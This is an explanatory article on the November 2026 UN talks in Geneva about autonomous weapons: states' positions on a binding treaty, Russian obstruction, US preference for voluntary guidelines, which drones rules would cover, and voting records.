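The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. They wanted to finish within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

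Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. It also objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so delegates had to begin in an informal format, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On the Thursday, Russian diplomats repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The procedural disputes took so much time that the conference never reviewed how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

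Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend a legal status for it, so a binding protocol remains possible. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

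The verb matters because a mandate to negotiate normally means that governments intend to reach an agreement they can sign. A group that elaborates a text can finish its work by producing another set of recommendations. Still, the new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which asked only for elements.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it positively or negatively, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the compromise "watered-down", and an unnamed campaigner told KPBS it was a "nothing burger". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

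Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that the weapons were likely to spread during the delay because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or even make. Ackerman argued in 2015 that much the same fact made a ban pointless. Hehir sees it as a reason to hurry, although a rule agreed by governments would not directly stop a criminal from building such a weapon.

### Did Russia block a treaty alone?

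News reports disagree about who was to blame, partly because some describe who obstructed the meeting and others who opposed binding rules. The Guardian's account, relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, focuses on obstruction. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. But according to the same account, the United States was unwilling to commit to a binding treaty.

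Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan for binding rules. The Swiss broadcaster RTS names only the United States and Russia. The Associated Press reports that activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language but mostly blamed Russia for the week's obstruction.

These accounts are compatible. Russia did the most to slow the conference down, but the seven-state proposal would almost certainly have failed even if Russia had not attended. The United States wanted five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and its objection alone would have been enough to block the proposal.

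The Guardian also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opposed to a binding law. Turkey put its opposition on record in September, but the listing is harder to reconcile with France's position. France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be one for negotiating an instrument. In November it was trying to build support for a mixture of binding and voluntary rules, according to Head Topics. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement promised to seek a binding ban, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). So some of these countries may have opposed the seven states' timetable, or doubted it could succeed, more than they opposed the idea of a treaty.

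### Which drones would the rules reach?

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), many governments and campaigners would ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under restrictions. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation, suggested limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against what kinds of target.

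The table applies the ICRC's version to weapons from earlier sections. The last column is an inference, because many cases would depend on a treaty's exact wording.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | the pilot | outside both parts |
| Ordinary Shahed | whoever enters the coordinates | outside both parts |
| Harpy, searching for radars | the weapon | regulated |
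| Interceptor that finds enemy drones by itself | the weapon | regulated |
| FPV drone that attacks any vehicle it recognises | the weapon | regulated, or banned if too unpredictable |
| Russell's imagined quadcopter | the weapon | banned |

Most AI-guided drones now in use probably belong in the first row, so even a strict treaty would not restrict them. Drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures reported by KPBS, which says people still control such drones remotely. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not address those deaths unless it also covered piloted drones.

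Some drones are hard to classify. The experts' description depends on what a weapon can do, so it covers a drone with an automatic attack mode even if the owner never uses that mode. But it could exclude a swarm whose software only assigns each drone a tank within a formation that an officer has chosen.

States disagree about how much of the two-part structure survived the September revisions. France told the preparatory meeting that the text confirms the structure, with clear prohibitions. Brazil thought the prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba regretted that the structure was gone. The ICRC said the text no longer included the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, despite broad support for both. What remains mainly restates that states may not use weapons in ways that already break the law.

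### Would any rule limit numbers?

Nobody in these talks is close to proposing a cap on the number of weapons. The rules under discussion concern how a weapon selects its target and how people supervise it, so a country could make 7 million drones with terminal guidance and still comply with the treaty that the seven states wanted.

A ban could limit production of the weapons it covered, but the CCW's bans don't always include production. Its protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans their use and transfer but does not mention manufacturing. In September the experts also dropped references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, according to a Human Rights Watch analysis reported by IANS. Turkey had insisted that nothing in the text should restrict industry or require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the UN transcript of 4 September. India has also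 asked for rules that don't impede research and development.

A rule requiring human approval for each attack would limit the number of attacks only through the number of people available to approve them. Suppose an army has 1,000 operators. If each spends 20 minutes per attack flying an ordinary FPV drone, they can make 3,000 attacks an hour. If software flies the drones and each operator spends one minute approving a target, they can approve 60,000 an hour. Such a rule would therefore still allow far more attacks than pilots could make by hand, unless it also required enough time for each decision.

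In the rules under discussion, diplomats have concentrated on the part of the 2015 letter about meaningful human control, rather than on its warning about cheap mass production.

### Why governments disagree

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers AI weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, presumably through greater accuracy. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

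The American delegation agreed that human judgement matters but objected to making "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase the experts debated, into a single standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the delegation's argument that the phrase is new and that the law of war doesn't require it. The Americans added that states mean different things by "human control" and similar terms, and they would rather spell out what existing law requires. In September they asked for a multi-year mandate, with separate groups for legal and technical questions, and for states to share information voluntarily about their practices.

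The American argument has some force, because a pilot who marks a truck, a commander who sends a swarm into a valley and an engineer who writes the targeting software all exercise some control, and a treaty would have to say whose control counts. But the seven states would answer that negotiations are meant to define such terms. Norway said much the same in September, and added that the unresolved questions should not delay the start of negotiations.

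India wants more discussion without a deadline. It told the preparatory meeting that countries live in "different security realities" and that rules shouldn't stigmatise new technology. China and Pakistan are armed and hostile neighbours, so India has reason to avoid a promise that one of them might not keep. Israel's statement was shorter and gave no such security reasons. It praised the CCW as the right forum and noted that the experts had not prejudged the legal status of their recommendations. Israel makes and exports Harpy, which even a lenient treaty would probably regulate.

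China has sounded more open. Human Rights Watch listed it among the 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021, but noted that China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would leave it free to develop and stockpile them. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that China had expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. But in its own statement in September, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate agreed by consensus. In 2018 it had also suggested a very narrow definition, limited to weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that keep learning by themselves. No army is known to want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict China.

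Ukraine was also among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. Ukraine depends on drones, but its manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike, RBC-Ukraine reports, and a drone whose pilot picks the target would stay legal. Ukraine would have more to lose from a treaty that covered terminal guidance or capped numbers.

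Supporters of a treaty argue that it is urgent. Austria said in September that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Ireland said that armies increasingly use such systems on the battlefield. Mexico wanted diplomacy to move as fast as the technology, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Associated Press in November that "diplomats are very slow."

Few of the countries that would have to give up the most are among the supporters. The strongest military powers are among the most reluctant, while many weaker ones want a ban, as was the case when Russell spoke in Geneva in 2015.

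### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so one country can't veto its resolutions, but resolutions on a subject like this aren't binding. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. Later that year the Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations".

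In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. A News reports that, according to the ICRC, 163 of the UN's 193 members called in it for negotiations on an instrument. The other 30 could have voted against, abstained or been absent. They could include every major producer of AI-guided weapons, so the total doesn't show that any major producer supports negotiations.

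A vote for such a resolution is also a weaker commitment than it may appear. Far fewer than 163 countries asked for binding rules in Geneva. A government can vote for negotiations in October, oppose a tight deadline in November and still refuse to sign any resulting treaty.

### National rules and political declarations

The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It allows them but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, such as drones with ordinary terminal guidance, don't need this review.

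In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Tan. The government had not published a new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled those that the Americans had helped remove in Geneva, so they may have wanted to avoid international commitments stricter than their own next policy. The new version could also be close to the old one. A president can rewrite a national policy without asking any other country, so it does little to reassure rivals.

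Governments have also signed political declarations on military AI, including one the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing countries promise, for example, to test military AI properly, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban any weapon or limit how many a country may have.

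A separate series of international summits has produced similar voluntary promises, but they have lost support among the most important countries. China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

### Have the United States and China talked about weapons?

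The most specific understanding between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but made no such promise about drones.

Two years later, the American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The two leaders had met that week at a summit of Pacific countries, RBC-Ukraine reports. Even if the account is accurate, discussing the need for control falls well short of agreeing on a rule, and neither government is known to have changed its plans as a result.

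A short joint statement might still be useful. The two presidents could declare, for instance, that a person must approve the first shot in any encounter between their forces. That would address accidental escalation without requiring either country to order fewer weapons or open its factories to inspection, and they wouldn't need the consent of 126 other CCW members. But it would do little to limit the number of weapons, and neither side could easily check the other's software.

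### A treaty without the major producers, or a weak one with them?

After the failure in 2021, diplomats told A News that a ban would be of little use if it covered only countries that don't make autonomous weapons. Singapore said in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the countries most able to develop and operate the weapons. South Korea also wanted all the major states in the process, and South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against moving them to another forum.

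This objection is strong for a race between major powers. A treaty signed by Austria and Panama won't lead the United States or China to reduce its drone orders, because a country that fears its rival needs a promise from that rival.

A treaty without the major producers could still shrink their export market, if its members stopped buying autonomous weapons, and could stigmatize the weapons. The mine treaty gives mixed evidence on the effect of stigma. The United States never joined it, but barely used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, then supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia never joined either, and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Stigma may therefore restrain a country that cares about its reputation and has other weapons, without restraining its rival.

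A weak agreement that included the producers might not restrain them. Turkey accepted the experts' text only after stating that the word "must" referred to duties that states already have. If the United States and Russia joined a treaty on the same understanding, they might not have to change anything. Human Rights Watch warned in 2021 that voluntary measures could allow widespread use of the weapons. Governments might also cite a weak agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

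The best test of a weak agreement is whether it would make any major producer do something new. A treaty that banned nothing would still pass if it required states to have a person approve each target and to keep a record of the approval, but a general statement that human judgement is important would not.

States can make more than one kind of agreement about a weapon, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members strengthened a protocol that restricts mines without banning them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted it. Many other governments thought it too weak, and the following year they agreed on a total ban outside the CCW. Countries that had accepted the protocol still had to follow it, even if they rejected the ban.

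Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same by agreeing among themselves to ban weapons that target people, while they keep working in Geneva on rules for everyone else. The General Assembly could also host the negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The CCW is likely to be slow even if its new mandate succeeds. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine, but the CCW's experts have until 2028. A binding protocol would then take effect six months after 20 countries had accepted it. The blinding-laser protocol entered into force almost three years after its adoption, and with a similar delay a new protocol would do so in 2031. Talks outside the CCW could be quicker, but Russia has called using other forums counterproductive, and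 India objects to parallel sets of rules. Either country could use such talks as a reason to stop cooperating in the CCW.
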